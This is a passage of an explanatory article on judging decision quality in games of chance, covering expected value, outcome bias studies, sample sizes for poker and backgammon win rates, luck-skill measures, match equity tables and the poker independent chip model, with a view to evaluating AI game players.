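# Defining and Measuring Good Play in Games of Chance and Skill, for Training and Evaluating AI

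## Good decisions, good outcomes and expected value

In games of chance and skill, both the players' choices and random events affect who wins. The random events are dice throws in backgammon and the cards dealt in poker. A player can therefore choose well and still lose, or choose badly and win. This is a problem for developers of game-playing programs, because luck affects both the wins and losses a program learns from and any ranking based only on wins. Developers need a definition of good play other than winning, and the usual one starts from expected value.

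### A bet that goes wrong

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a man who will receive a prize for visiting a holiday property. He must choose in advance between $200 for certain and a spin of a fair roulette wheel that pays $300 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Suppose two visitors, Ann and Ben, get this offer. Ben takes the $200. Ann takes the spin, and she gets nothing because the wheel stops on a losing number.

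If the aim is money, Ann still made the better choice. The spin of the wheel is a chance event, a random event that no player controls. The return is the amount each visitor actually received, which was $0 for Ann and $200 for Ben. The expected value of a choice is its average return over all possible outcomes of the chance event, each weighted by its probability. The expected value of spinning is 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 0 = $240, which is $40 more than the cash.

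Variance, the average squared distance from the expected value, measures how widely the returns scatter. For Ann's choice it is 0.8 × (300 − 240)² + 0.2 × (0 − 240)² = 14,400, and its square root, the standard deviation, is $120. Ben's choice has a variance of zero. Ann's standard deviation is three times the difference in expected value between the two choices, so one spin is very weak evidence of who chose better.

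A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. "Always spin" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin, spin on heads and take the cash on tails", which has an expected value of $220. If the same offer came ten times, always spinning would be worth $2,400 on average, compared with $2,000 for always taking the cash. A player who always spun would still finish behind if the wheel paid six times or fewer, which happens in about 12% of such runs.

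We need one more term when a choice leads to other choices. Suppose the property company makes a second offer that lets any visitor who has $200 exchange it once for $500. The value of the first prize now depends on what the visitor will do next.

| Money in hand after the first prize | Expected final total if the visitor goes home | Expected final total if the visitor takes the second offer when able |
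|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $200 | $200 | $500 |
| $300 | $300 | $600 |

Each of the two right-hand columns is a value function, which estimates the expected return from a position if play continues under a stated policy. The figures here are exact, but in a real game they are nearly always estimates. Backgammon and poker players call the expected value of a position its equity. For a visitor who will go home, the spin is worth $240 and the cash $200. For a visitor who will take the second offer, the spin is worth 0.8 × 600 = $480 and the cash $500, so the cash is the better choice even though the wheel is the same.

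### Four things to specify

This gives a working definition. A decision is good if it maximises the expected value of a stated result, given what the player knew, who the opponents are and how play will continue. In symbols, let I be the player's information, a the action, σ the opponents' policies, π the policy the player will follow afterwards, and R the result. Then

Q(I, a) = E[R | I, a, σ, π],

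and a is a good decision at I if no other available action has a higher Q. One can often compute Q a single step at a time, by multiplying the value of each position that might come next by its probability and adding up. That is how the $480 came about.

The definition leaves the result, the information, the opponents and the continuation unspecified, and a different choice for any of them can change which action is good.

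Which choice is better depends on how the result is defined. Suppose Ann owes $200 tonight and cares only about whether she can pay. The result is then 1 if she pays and 0 if she does not, so the cash has an expected value of 1.0 and the spin has an expected value of 0.8. If she owes $250 instead, the cash has an expected value of 0 and the spin still has 0.8. Similarly, the best play in a poker hand can differ between a player who wants the most chips on average and one who wants to survive to the next round.

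The right choice depends on what Ann knows. The spin has a higher expected value than the cash whenever the chance of winning is above two thirds, since $300 × 2/3 = $200. Ann had good reason to believe the chance was 80%, so she was right to spin, even when the wheel was about to stop on a losing number. If a reliable friend had told her that this wheel pays only half the time, spinning would have been a mistake, because its expected value would have been $50 less than the cash.

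Ann's choices had no effect on the wheel. Suppose a host now puts $300 in each of four boxes, leaves a fifth empty, and lets Ann open one. If the host picks the empty box at random, always opening the leftmost box has an expected value of $240. If the host has noticed this habit and leaves the leftmost box empty, it is worth nothing. Choosing a box at random has an expected value of $240 against either host. Whether Ann's habit is good play therefore depends on how the host fills the boxes. The same is true of many decisions in poker, where opponents watch one another.

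The second offer showed the effect of the continuation. In backgammon, a move that leads to a complicated position may likewise be right for an expert who will play that position well and wrong for a beginner who will not. Two people who fill in the four blanks differently can disagree about a move even if neither has miscalculated.

### How people judge decisions

Few people grade decisions this way. Baron and Hershey used the $200-or-spin bet to study how people do grade them. Forty participants rated the quality of thinking behind a decision on a scale from −30 to +30. They were told that a fair wheel settled every outcome and that the decision-maker knew no more than they did. The average rating for taking the spin was +7.5 when the man won and −6.5 when he lost. Ratings differed even with the result of a spin he had declined. The average rating for taking the cash was +15.1 if he would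 have lost the spin and +9.3 if he would have won it.

On average, these raters preferred the cash, the choice with the lower expected value. A person may reasonably value a certain $200 above an uncertain $240, which amounts to filling in the first blank with something other than money. The raters' error is the difference between +7.5 and −6.5, because both numbers are ratings of the same choice. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias, which means letting the outcome affect the rating of a decision when the outcome carries no relevant information about the decision's quality.

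Their first experiment used medical cases. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 decisions from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to +3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable"). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain has a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. Students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs, the difference was 0.70 points. This probably understates the effect, because the students saw both versions of each case and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven also showed the bias. So did all four students who said they had not taken outcomes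 into account.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to a card game, students in a class on thinking and decision-making imagined a fellow student choosing decks on behalf of both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was an ordinary one, half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown make-up. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is a poor decision after a red card, which is a reason to think the mystery deck has more reds than blacks, and a good decision after a black card. Participants nevertheless trusted the winner more. Of those who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of those who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

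Twenty students is a small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, with hypotheses and exclusion rules registered beforehand. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. When the physician had decided to operate, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The effect sizes (d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings) were 1.10 and 0.77, both large by the usual standards of psychology.

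Nearly all the students said that outcomes are irrelevant, but most participants in the replication disagreed. Aiyer and colleagues asked them whether they should take the outcome into account, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and the averages in the four groups ranged from 4.13 to 4.49. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated decisions higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The effect size was d = 0.64, though with so few people the plausible range runs from 0.21 to 1.08. Participants answered the question after reading the outcome and rating the decision, so some may have answered high to justify the rating they had just given. Even so, most people outside a university do not seem to start from the principle that a decision should be judged separately from its outcome, and those who do accept it seem to have trouble applying it.

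The finding is robust, at least for this one story. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a stricter test in which the successful operation carried an 8% risk of death and the failed one only 2%. The physician whose patient died had made the safer decision, yet respondents rated it lower, at 0.88 against 1.66 for the riskier one. In a later wave of the survey, the ratings were 1.04 and 1.64.

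Outcome bias also persists when real money is at stake. In an experiment reported in *Understanding outcome bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) had people judge others whose effort they could observe perfectly, and luck still affected the judgments. Having an independent third party make the judgment did not reduce the bias. When the judges could choose whether to see the information about luck, they did not avoid it.

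Programs that write notes for themselves could in principle pick up the same fault. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested language-model agents that record a "lesson" after a chance success or failure with a tool, and measured whether the lesson changed which tool a fresh session of the same model would pick. After a lucky success with the worse tool, the lesson added almost nothing to the effect of the outcome alone (an estimated 0.002 in probability). Elsewhere in the experiment, there was an effect that neither of two countermeasures removed. The paper notes that avoiding a tool after a recent failure may be sensible unless the agent knows that each trial is independent of the last, because the failure may be a sign that the tool is now broken.

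### What a result can tell a judge

That caveat is the best defence of judging by outcomes. In the experiments, the judge knew everything the decision-maker knew, which is rare outside the laboratory. Baron and Hershey accept that when the judge knows less, the outcome is legitimate indirect evidence of what the decision-maker knew or how carefully they thought. If a space shuttle blows up and we know nothing else, we can reasonably suspect that somebody made a bad decision.

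*Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) reports an experiment in which an agent chose between a lottery and a safe payment for somebody else, who then divided a sum between the agent and a third person. Agents received less when the lottery's outcome made their choice look bad, whichever option they had chosen. The paper suggests that people carry over a habit of paying by results from ordinary life, where it makes sense because we often hire agents for expertise we cannot observe directly.

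Bronfman's *Rationality in Hindsight* goes further and argues that a result can be evidence about what sound reasoning supported, even for someone who had all the same information. In his example, a basketball fan has read everything about a star player's coming choice of team and expects him to stay, but the player leaves. If sound reasoning from the evidence favoured staying, then staying was the more likely event. The player's leaving therefore counts slightly against the view that sound reasoning favoured staying. The argument is convincing when the judge is unsure what the evidence supported, as most of us would be about a difficult backgammon position. It doesn't apply to roulette, where the odds are given and the judge has no such uncertainty.

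Researchers have also disagreed about whether experiments on judgment by outcomes show a bias. Hershey and Baron objected in 1992 that this work had not established that judging decisions by their outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that their objection rests on a probabilistic form of a logical fallacy, and that researchers can study how people use outcomes without first settling whether it is wrong to use them.

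Granting that a result is evidence, how much is it worth in a game with a lot of luck? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose a backgammon player had two plausible moves. The better one leaves a 55% chance of winning and the worse one 50%. A judge who did not see the move thinks each equally likely, and then learns that the player lost. The probability that the player made the better move is now

(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.474.

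The loss lowers the judge's confidence that the player chose the better move from 50% to about 47%. A win would have raised it to about 52%. If the player has a good reputation and the judge starts at 90%, a loss lowers that to 89%. In a game with hardly any luck, where the better move wins 95% of the time and the worse one 5%, a single loss lowers the judge's confidence from 50% to 5%. The backgammon figures overstate how much a result reveals, because they assume that only one decision in the game was in doubt. A judge who had seen the move and knew the two winning chances would learn nothing more about the decision from the result.

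A better result is also not always evidence of a better decision. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes copying the most successful as a reasonable shortcut so long as the more successful are better on average, and then collects cases in which they are not. In one model, by the organisation theorist James March, firms draw their performance from distributions with different averages and variances. As the number of competitors grows, the top place goes to the firm with the highest variance, almost regardless of its average. Pop music provides a real example. Among 8,297 acts in the American charts between 1980 and 2008, those that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40 and 45 on average, while the acts with the best predicted follow-up had peaked between 22 and 30.

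The property company's original wheel offer is another example. Visitors who leave with nothing must have taken the spin, because everyone who chose the cash leaves with money. If we rank visitors by what they take home, the people who made the better choice by spinning fill both the top and the bottom of the list.

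## What a win rate shows about skill

Results over many visits to the property company are a good guide to who chooses well. A player who always spins has a 12% chance of finishing behind after ten offers, but less than a one in a thousand chance after a hundred. This is why people rank players by win rate, the share of their games that they win, or by average winnings when the stakes vary.

Going from "Ann wins more than Ben" to "Ann plays better than Ben" takes four assumptions:

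- Both have played enough games for luck to even out.
- Both have faced comparable opponents, since anyone can improve a win rate by playing beginners.
- Neither has had better seats or better cards. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a test of language models on modern board games, handles this for its reference programs by putting each one in every seat equally often and giving them all the same opponents and random seeds.
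- Both were trying to win. A poker player can win most hands and still lose money, because the lost pots are bigger.

The number of games needed is usually larger than people expect, and some simple arithmetic gives it.

### How many games are enough

Suppose a player has a true edge of d, meaning that the expected return of each game is d above break-even. Suppose also that the return of a single game has standard deviation s. If the games are independent, their variances add, so the total return over n games has variance ns². Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard deviation of the average, called the standard error, is therefore s/√n.

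Over many games, the average lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true edge about 95% of the time. To tell an edge of d from zero at that level, we need 1.96 × s/√n to be no larger than d, which gives

n ≈ (1.96 × s / d)².

Halving the edge or doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of games needed. Over n games, a player whose true edge is d has only an even chance of averaging more than d and passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 2.80, which roughly doubles n.

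Poker players measure an edge in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's edge at around 5 bb/100. Online poker results in *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) imply a standard deviation of about 85 big blinds per 100 hands at tables of around six players. With these figures, reducing the 95% margin of error to the size of the edge takes (1.96 × 85 / 5)², or about 1,110, blocks of 100 hands. Playing those 111,000 hands would take at least 1,400 hours at a single table.

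Results vary more in two-player ("heads-up") poker. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) lists the results of professionals who played heads-up against the program DeepStack. Among the 11 who completed 3,000 hands, the median standard deviation works out to about 190 big blinds per 100 hands. With that much variation, showing the same 5 bb/100 edge would take about 555,000 hands. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 to have GPT-5.4 play 5,000 hands at its highest reasoning setting. At that rate, 555,000 hands would cost more than $200,000.

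In 2015, four of the best heads-up specialists each played 20,000 hands against a program named Claudico. The organisers dealt every hand twice, with the cards reversed, to reduce the role of luck. The humans won by 9.16 bb/100, nearly double a strong professional's usual edge. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, calls this a relatively decisive win, although it was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Carnegie Mellon University, where he and two colleagues had built Claudico, described the same score as a statistical tie. *DeepStack* (2017) cites the match as evidence that even 80,000 games may be too few to separate players of considerably different skill.

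The individual scores are even harder to interpret. Bjorn Li won about 26 bb/100, Doug Polk 11 and Dong Kim 4, while Jason Les lost 4. Two months earlier, Polk had published a ranking with himself first, Kim second and Li third. The match doesn't prove that ranking wrong. With a standard deviation of 190, the standard error of the difference between two players over 20,000 hands each is about 19 bb/100, so even the gap of 30 between Li and Les is less than two standard errors. Kim later lost the least of four professionals who played a stronger program, Libratus, but *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) notes that the variance was too high to compare the four with one another.

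Backgammon has the same problem. Zare (2000), in *Fundamental Equation of Luck and Skill*, imagines playing 25 one-point matches, each a single game, against a program that wins 60% of the time. The program would win 15 on average, with a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 2.4. It would win 12 or fewer, and so lose the series, about 15% of the time, and win 18 or more another 15% of the time.

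Eighteen is also the number of wins needed to pass the 95% test, because a fair coin lands at least that far from an even split in only about 4% of runs. The series is therefore as likely to put the weaker player ahead as it is to establish who is stronger. By the formula, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per match and an edge of 0.1 over an even score, it would take about 96 matches to establish who is stronger, and about twice that to do so reliably.

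### Match length

The 60% in Zare's example is for one-point matches. Most serious backgammon matches are longer, and the first player to reach an agreed number of points wins. The better player wins a larger share of these because some of the luck cancels out within the match.

The First Internet Backgammon Server, known as FIBS, has a formula for the effect. freerangestats.info's *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015) gives it as

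P = 1 − 1 / (10^(D√N / 2000) + 1),

where P is the probability that the higher-rated player wins, D is the difference between the two ratings and N is the number of points needed to win the match. A 60% favourite in one-point matches is about 350 rating points ahead. Putting that into the formula gives the following figures, with the number of matches from the sample-size formula in the last column.

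| Points needed to win the match | Favourite's win rate | Matches needed to detect the edge (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 96 |
| 3 | 67% | 34 |
| 5 | 71% | 21 |
| 7 | 75% | 16 |
| 11 | 79% | 11 |

The players' skill is the same throughout this table, but the win rate can be 60% or 79% depending on the format, so a win rate means little unless we know the match length. For a master against a beginner, freerangestats.info's *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) puts the win rate at about 75% in one-point matches and nearly 100% in matches to 11 or more. The saving in the last column is smaller than it looks, since a long match contains many games.

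The exact figures depend on the square root in the formula, which probably has no strong theoretical basis, according to the 2015 article. The true relationship is probably more complicated because players can raise the stakes during a game with the doubling cube.

Ratings are noisy because they are calculated from noisy results. After Zare's 25 matches, a program that is really 350 points ahead could easily appear to be 825 points ahead or 65 points behind.

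### Why leaders fall back

So far we have assumed the player was chosen before the games began. A win rate is even less reliable evidence of skill when we choose whoever finished first on a leaderboard, because a player can finish first by being lucky.

If ten heads-up poker programs of equal skill each play 5,000 hands against the same opponent, with a standard deviation of 190 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), each program's win rate has a standard error of about 27 bb/100. The highest of the ten win rates will be, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The highest-scoring program will therefore look about 41 bb/100 better than it is, which is eight times the edge of a strong professional.

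Provost and colleagues ran nearly this experiment. They had language models and a few simple programs play 5,000 hands each against a superhuman poker program. Only two agents finished ahead in chips: GPT-5.4, which won 29 bb/100, and Claude Opus 4.6, which won 21 bb/100. But their luck-adjusted scores, which subtract an estimate of the luck in each result, were −18 and −20 bb/100. The model with the best luck-adjusted score, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, had lost 26 bb/100 in chips and would have ranked sixth by winnings. Across all 19 agents, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two scores was 26 bb/100, almost exactly what we would expect from the standard error above.

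Public contests between language models are often shorter. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day poker tournament among nine models, which TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes to its consistent play. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* reports that the tournament lasted 3,799 hands. If the nine models had been equally good, had all played every hand, and their results had varied as much as the online players' did, the winner would still have finished around 20 bb/100 ahead, or about $16,000 at those stakes. o3 may well have been the best player there, but first place is weak evidence of it. *Poker Arena* tests seven models over 50 sessions of 1,000 hands, which by the same rough calculation is enough to separate two models whose true win rates differ by about 10 bb/100.

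Small samples are common outside poker too. In the board-game test, each model's score in each game comes from 12 appearances, and a plain win rate over 12 three-player games has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) tests language models on simple video games, with five attempts at each level. On some levels one model won all five and another won none. Two equally good models would show a gap that large with probability 0.008, but with so many pairs of models and levels, a few such gaps will turn up by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) notes that about five repetitions can be enough for stable scores on question-answering tests, but argues that strategic games need more because each result also depends on the opponent's moves.

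The tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average when measured again is called regression to the mean. Suppose the true edges in a group of players have average m and variance τ², and that we observe one player's average result x over n games. If true edges and luck both follow a bell curve, the best guess at that player's true edge is

m + r(x − m), where r = τ² / (τ² + s²/n).

The fraction r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between players. In a short contest s²/n is large, so r is close to zero and we should expect most of a leader's advantage to disappear. As the contest gets longer, r approaches one.

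Potter van Loon and colleagues compared online poker players' win rates in one six-month period with their win rates in the next. They sorted everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first period into tenths by win rate. The top tenth had won 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), and those who kept playing won 5.1 bb/100 in the next six months. The bottom tenth went from losing 36.1 bb/100 to losing 5.9.

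The winners had almost certainly not become worse at poker. The players' skill was nearly constant, and the winners' results fell because their early luck did not last. When the researchers compared players' first 1,000 hands with their next 1,000, each extra 1 bb/100 in the first set predicted only an extra 0.066 bb/100 in the second. With 10,000 hands in each set, the figure was 0.152. After the researchers corrected for the noise in both sets, it was between 0.86 and 1.11, close to the 1 we would see if skill had not changed at all.

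### Evidence that skill shows in the long run

The same data show that the winners were not merely lucky. In a game of pure chance, the top and bottom tenths would have had the same results in the second period, but they were 11 bb/100 apart. Potter van Loon and colleagues had records of 77 million hands, or 456 million if each player in a hand counts separately, from October 2009 to September 2010. For individual players, results in the first half of the year explained only about 2% of the variation in the second half. When the researchers pooled the players into a hundred groups by their earlier win rates, so that each group acted as one player with about two million hands, the first half explained 67% of the variation.

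They also asked how many hands it takes for skill to matter more than luck. Their answer, about 1,500, is the paper's best-known number, but it comes from comparing only the best 1% of players with the worst 1%. The researchers ranked players on their first six months, this time dividing each player's average winnings by its standard error so that a few lucky hands could not put someone at the top. They then drew hands at random from each group's next six months and compared the totals. With 1,471 hands on each side, the better group was ahead 75% of the time. They chose 75% because if skill decides half of all contests and a coin toss decides the rest, the better player wins 50% + 25%.

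It takes 1,500 hands before one of the best players in a large population will usually, though far from always, have done better than one of the worst. The average difference between the two groups was 21.2 bb/100. If the groups are instead the best and worst tenths, the threshold rises to 6,512 hands. The comparison is indirect because the two groups had mostly played other people, and the authors expect skill to show sooner if they played at the same table.

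It takes many more hands to establish a difference with 95% confidence than for the better side to be ahead 75% of the time. By the sample-size formula, establishing the 21.2 bb/100 gap between the extreme groups would take about 12,000 hands from each side, and establishing a 5 bb/100 gap between two good players would take more than 220,000 from each.

Tournament results support the same conclusion. In *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, Levitt and Miles (2011) studied the 2010 World Series of Poker, which had 57 tournaments and more than 32,000 entrants. Before looking at the results, they classified 720 players as highly skilled based on published rankings, a previous World Series win, or a place among the top money winners of 2009. This kept their measure of skill independent of the results they were studying. The 720 players made a return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone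 else lost 15.6%.

Much of that gap came from a single tournament, the Main Event, which accounted for 36% of entry money and paid its winner nearly $9 million. Without it, the returns were 9.8% and −13.8%. Levitt and Miles call the overall 46-point difference highly significant, but a rough calculation from the spread of prizes in their data puts it at only about two standard errors, because a few enormous prizes strongly affect the average.

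Another of their comparisons depends less on the big prizes. They paired each skilled player with each of the other entrants in the same tournament, keeping only pairs in which at least one player had won money. The skilled player finished higher in 54.9% of these pairs. Baseball teams that had reached the playoffs the year before won 55.7% of their games against teams that had not.

Some signs of skill predicted results better than others. Previous winners of a World Series event lost 14.3% as a group, hardly better than the players not identified as skilled. Winning one tournament, even against hundreds or thousands of opponents, is limited evidence of skill because it is a single result.

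### How much skill does a game have?

People often want a single figure for how much of a game is luck, such as "backgammon is 80% luck". Unless someone defines what the percentage measures, The Gammon Press is right to object that no experiment could show whether 80% or 90% was correct.

Cloud and Laber offer one answer. Draw two players at random from some population, let them play, and call the result Y. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the players' skill ratings and C the chance events, such as the order of the cards. The variance of Y then splits into

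V(Y) = V[E(Y | ρ₁, ρ₂)] + E{V[E(Y | C, ρ₁, ρ₂) | ρ₁, ρ₂]} + E[V(Y | C, ρ₁, ρ₂)].

The first term, skill, measures how much the expected result changes from one pair of ratings to another. The second, chance, measures how much the cards or dice shift the expected result once we know the ratings. The last term covers everything else, including the players' own random choices and any circular pattern in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which a single rating per player cannot describe.

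In a simplified version of their example game, each player has a skill level from 1 to 10. A fair coin decides half of all games. In the other half, the player with the higher level wins, and players with equal levels draw. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If all ten levels are equally common in the population, skill accounts for 24% of the variance in results. That share falls to 17% if the population contains only levels 5 and 6, and to zero if everyone is at level 5.

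The rules are the same each time, so the skill share describes the game and a group of players together. In practice, people tend to choose opponents near their own level, and Potter van Loon and colleagues point out that this increases the influence of chance even in chess and bridge. This matching may also help explain why Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, found few distinct levels of ability in most of the sports and games they studied, compared with the dominance hierarchies of people and animals.

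The backgammon player behind freerangestats.info used a strong program to analyse about 650 of his own matches. The program calculated each player's error rate, which is the average value the player gave up per decision. The difference between the two players' error rates predicted the winner 65% of the time, while the program's estimate of his luck with the dice predicted the winner 97.9% of the time. He mostly played people of similar ability, and error rates would have predicted the winner far more often against a beginner.

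When Cloud and Laber analysed the hands played against DeepStack, they estimated that the cards explained only 0% to 2% of the variance in profit per hand for most players. They warn that this chance term does not measure luck, because it counts only how far the cards favour one side on average, so the result does not mean that poker is 98% skill. If you and a machine both choose at random in rock-paper-scissors, the chance term is zero, although luck decides every round.

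Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess, from thousands or millions of results in each game, rather than splitting up single games. They measure skill by the spread of the ratings, which widens the more skill matters. As a benchmark, they replace a random half of the results in a chess database with coin tosses and treat this as a game of half skill and half chance. According to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020), a summary of the paper's published version, the standard deviation of ratings was over 170 for chess, 45 for the half-random chess and no more than 30 for poker. The 2017 paper found that poker involved about as much skill as chess with three-quarters of the results replaced by coin tosses.

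Duersch and colleagues report that poker is mostly luck, while Potter van Loon and colleagues report that skill takes over after 1,500 hands. Both can be right, because the first result describes single contests between the people who happened to play on one site, and the second compares the extremes of a different population over many hands. Duersch and colleagues agree that skill prevails with repetition. In their data, a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent is ahead about 75% of the time after a hundred games.

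For the same reason, win rates from different games can't be compared as measures of skill. *Ludometrics* (2018) treats luck and skill as separate scales, so a game can have little of both, like noughts and crosses, or a lot of both, like poker. The best poker players may be much more skilled at their game than the best players of bezique, an old card game, are at theirs, yet win about as often.

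### What the win rate does well

The win rate, measured as the average return over n games, is a noisy but unbiased estimate of a player's expected value against those opponents, in those seats and under those rules. More refined measures can be biased. The win rate may be far off after 25 games, but it isn't systematically too high or too low, provided that the players fix the number of games in advance and nobody picks out the winner afterwards. Playing more games reduces the expected error, and enough games make it as small as we like.

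We can also calculate a win rate without a model of the game. We do not need to know the hidden cards, the probability of each dice throw or the value of any position, or to have a judge who plays better than the players. This is useful when a player does something that experts think is wrong. In close to 10% of its hands, Claudico limped, which means it entered the pot by just matching the big blind, where most strong players would raise or fold. One popular poker book calls limping inevitably a losing play, and a judge who agreed would have marked Claudico down each time. But the professionals who analysed the match told Ganzfried that Claudico seemed to have made a profit overall on the hands it limped.

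## Which result counts, and what the player could know

Counting wins is a suitable measure of good play only if the goal is to win the most games. A backgammon player scores one point for an ordinary win, two for a gammon (when the loser has not yet taken any checkers off the board) and three for a backgammon (when the loser also has a checker stuck far behind). A player trying to win the most games will sometimes play a roll differently from one trying to score the most points, and the best move for winning a match can depend on the score.

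### Games, points and matches

eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 1 away* lists rollout results for opening rolls when each player needs one more point, so whoever wins the game wins the match. In a rollout, a strong program plays a position out thousands of times and averages the outcomes. With an opening roll of 6-4, running with one of the two rearmost checkers wins 50.38% of the time, while making a block with two checkers on the player's own 2-point wins 49.38%.

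But the block wins a gammon or better 19.03% of the time, against 16.29% for running, and loses one slightly less often. If every gammon counted double and every backgammon triple, the block would be worth 0.031 points on average and running 0.010. At this score, running still wins the match more often, by one percentage point, despite its lower expected points. The point values are rough because both sides in these rollouts played only to win, without trying to win or avoid gammons.

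At other scores a gammon is worth something, and players use a match equity table to work out how much. The table gives the probability of winning the match, called match equity, at the start of a game for every score, assuming equally good players. These figures, in per cent, come from Kazaross's *Match Equities*.

| Points the player needs | Opponent needs 1 | Opponent needs 2 | Opponent needs 3 | Opponent needs 4 | Opponent needs 5 |
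|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 67.7 | 75.1 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| 2 | 32.3 | 50.0 | 59.9 | 66.9 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 40.1 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 64.8 |
| 4 | 18.6 | 33.1 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 35.2 | 42.3 | 50.0 |

Kazaross and David Rockwell made the table by having the program GNU Backgammon play out every score in a 15-point match 38,880 times. The table is a value function for the policy of a strong program playing against itself.

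To use the table, we multiply the chance of each result by the match equity at the score it leads to, then add the products. Suppose a player needs two points and the opponent needs one. A single win ties the match, giving the player a 50% match equity, a gammon wins the match, and any loss loses it. In eXtreme Gammon's rollouts for an opening 6-2 at this score, moving one checker from the 13-point to the 5-point wins a single game 35.28% of the time and a gammon 14.44% of the time, so the match equity is 0.3528 × 50% + 14.44% = 32.1%. Another move, which advances a back checker and a checker from the 13-point, wins 1.6 percentage points more games but fewer gammons, so its match equity is 32.0%. When both players need one point, that second move is clearly better, at 50.65% against 49.31%.

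A player can also expect to gain points from a game and still be more likely to lose the match. Anthon's *GNU Backgammon Manual V1.00.0* gives an example in which a player trails 1–3 in a match to five, and the stake of the current game has already doubled to two points. The player will win 60% of the time, half of those with a gammon, and lose 40%, a quarter of those with a gammon. The player therefore gains 0.8 points on average. But any loss ends the match, while an ordinary win levels it at 3–3 and a gammon wins it, so the player's chance of winning the match is 0.3 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 45%.

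The doubling cube creates the clearest conflict. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake, and the opponent must either accept or concede the game at the current stake. *The five point match* includes a position in which the player offered the double has a 29.21% chance of winning. When playing for money, that player loses an average of 0.972 times the original stake by accepting and exactly the original stake by refusing, so accepting is right.

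The same position could also arise in a match where both players need two points. If the player refuses, they still need two points while the opponent needs one, which gives them a 32.3% chance of winning the match, according to the table. If they accept, the game is worth two points and decides the match, so their chance is about 29%, though it might shift a little because neither side would now care about gammons. The player should refuse, because this wins the match about three percentage points more often, even though it gives up points on average.

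The table's entry of 32.3% was 31.85% in an older table, and Kazaross confirmed the higher figure with a second program. Changes of this size hardly matter in practice. By one estimate, a program using the new table would win 50.04% of 11-point matches against the same program using a rival table. The table's assumption that the players are equally skilled matters more, and GNU Backgammon comes with separate tables for players 50 or 100 rating points apart.

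### Chips and prize money

Tournament poker has a similar problem. Players cannot exchange their chips for cash. They play until one person has all the chips, and the prizes depend on the order in which the others are eliminated. The usual way to put a money value on a player's chips is the independent chip model, which goes back to a 1986 article by the poker writer Mason Malmuth.

The model sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to that player's share of the chips. For second place, it removes the winner's chips and uses each remaining player's share of what is left, then repeats this for each lower place. If x₁ and x₂ are two players' shares, the chance that they finish first and second in that order is x₁ × x₂ / (1 − x₁). Multiplying a player's chance of each place by its prize and adding the results gives that player's expected prize money.

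*Gambler's Ruin and the ICM* (Diaconis and Ethier, 2020) applies the Independent Chip Model (ICM) to the last three players in the main event of the 2019 World Series of Poker, who had 326.8, 120.4 and 67.6 million chips. The remaining prizes were $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. Dividing the money in proportion to chips would have given the leader $12.7 million, more than first prize, and the last player $2.6 million, less than third prize. The model gives the three players $8.39 million, $6.29 million and $5.33 million.

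Suppose instead that the three had equal stacks, so that each position was worth $6.67 million. One of them can now bet everything against one opponent with a 55% chance of winning. A win leaves that player with two thirds of the chips against one remaining opponent, which is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 6 = $8.67 million. A loss means third place and $4 million. The average is

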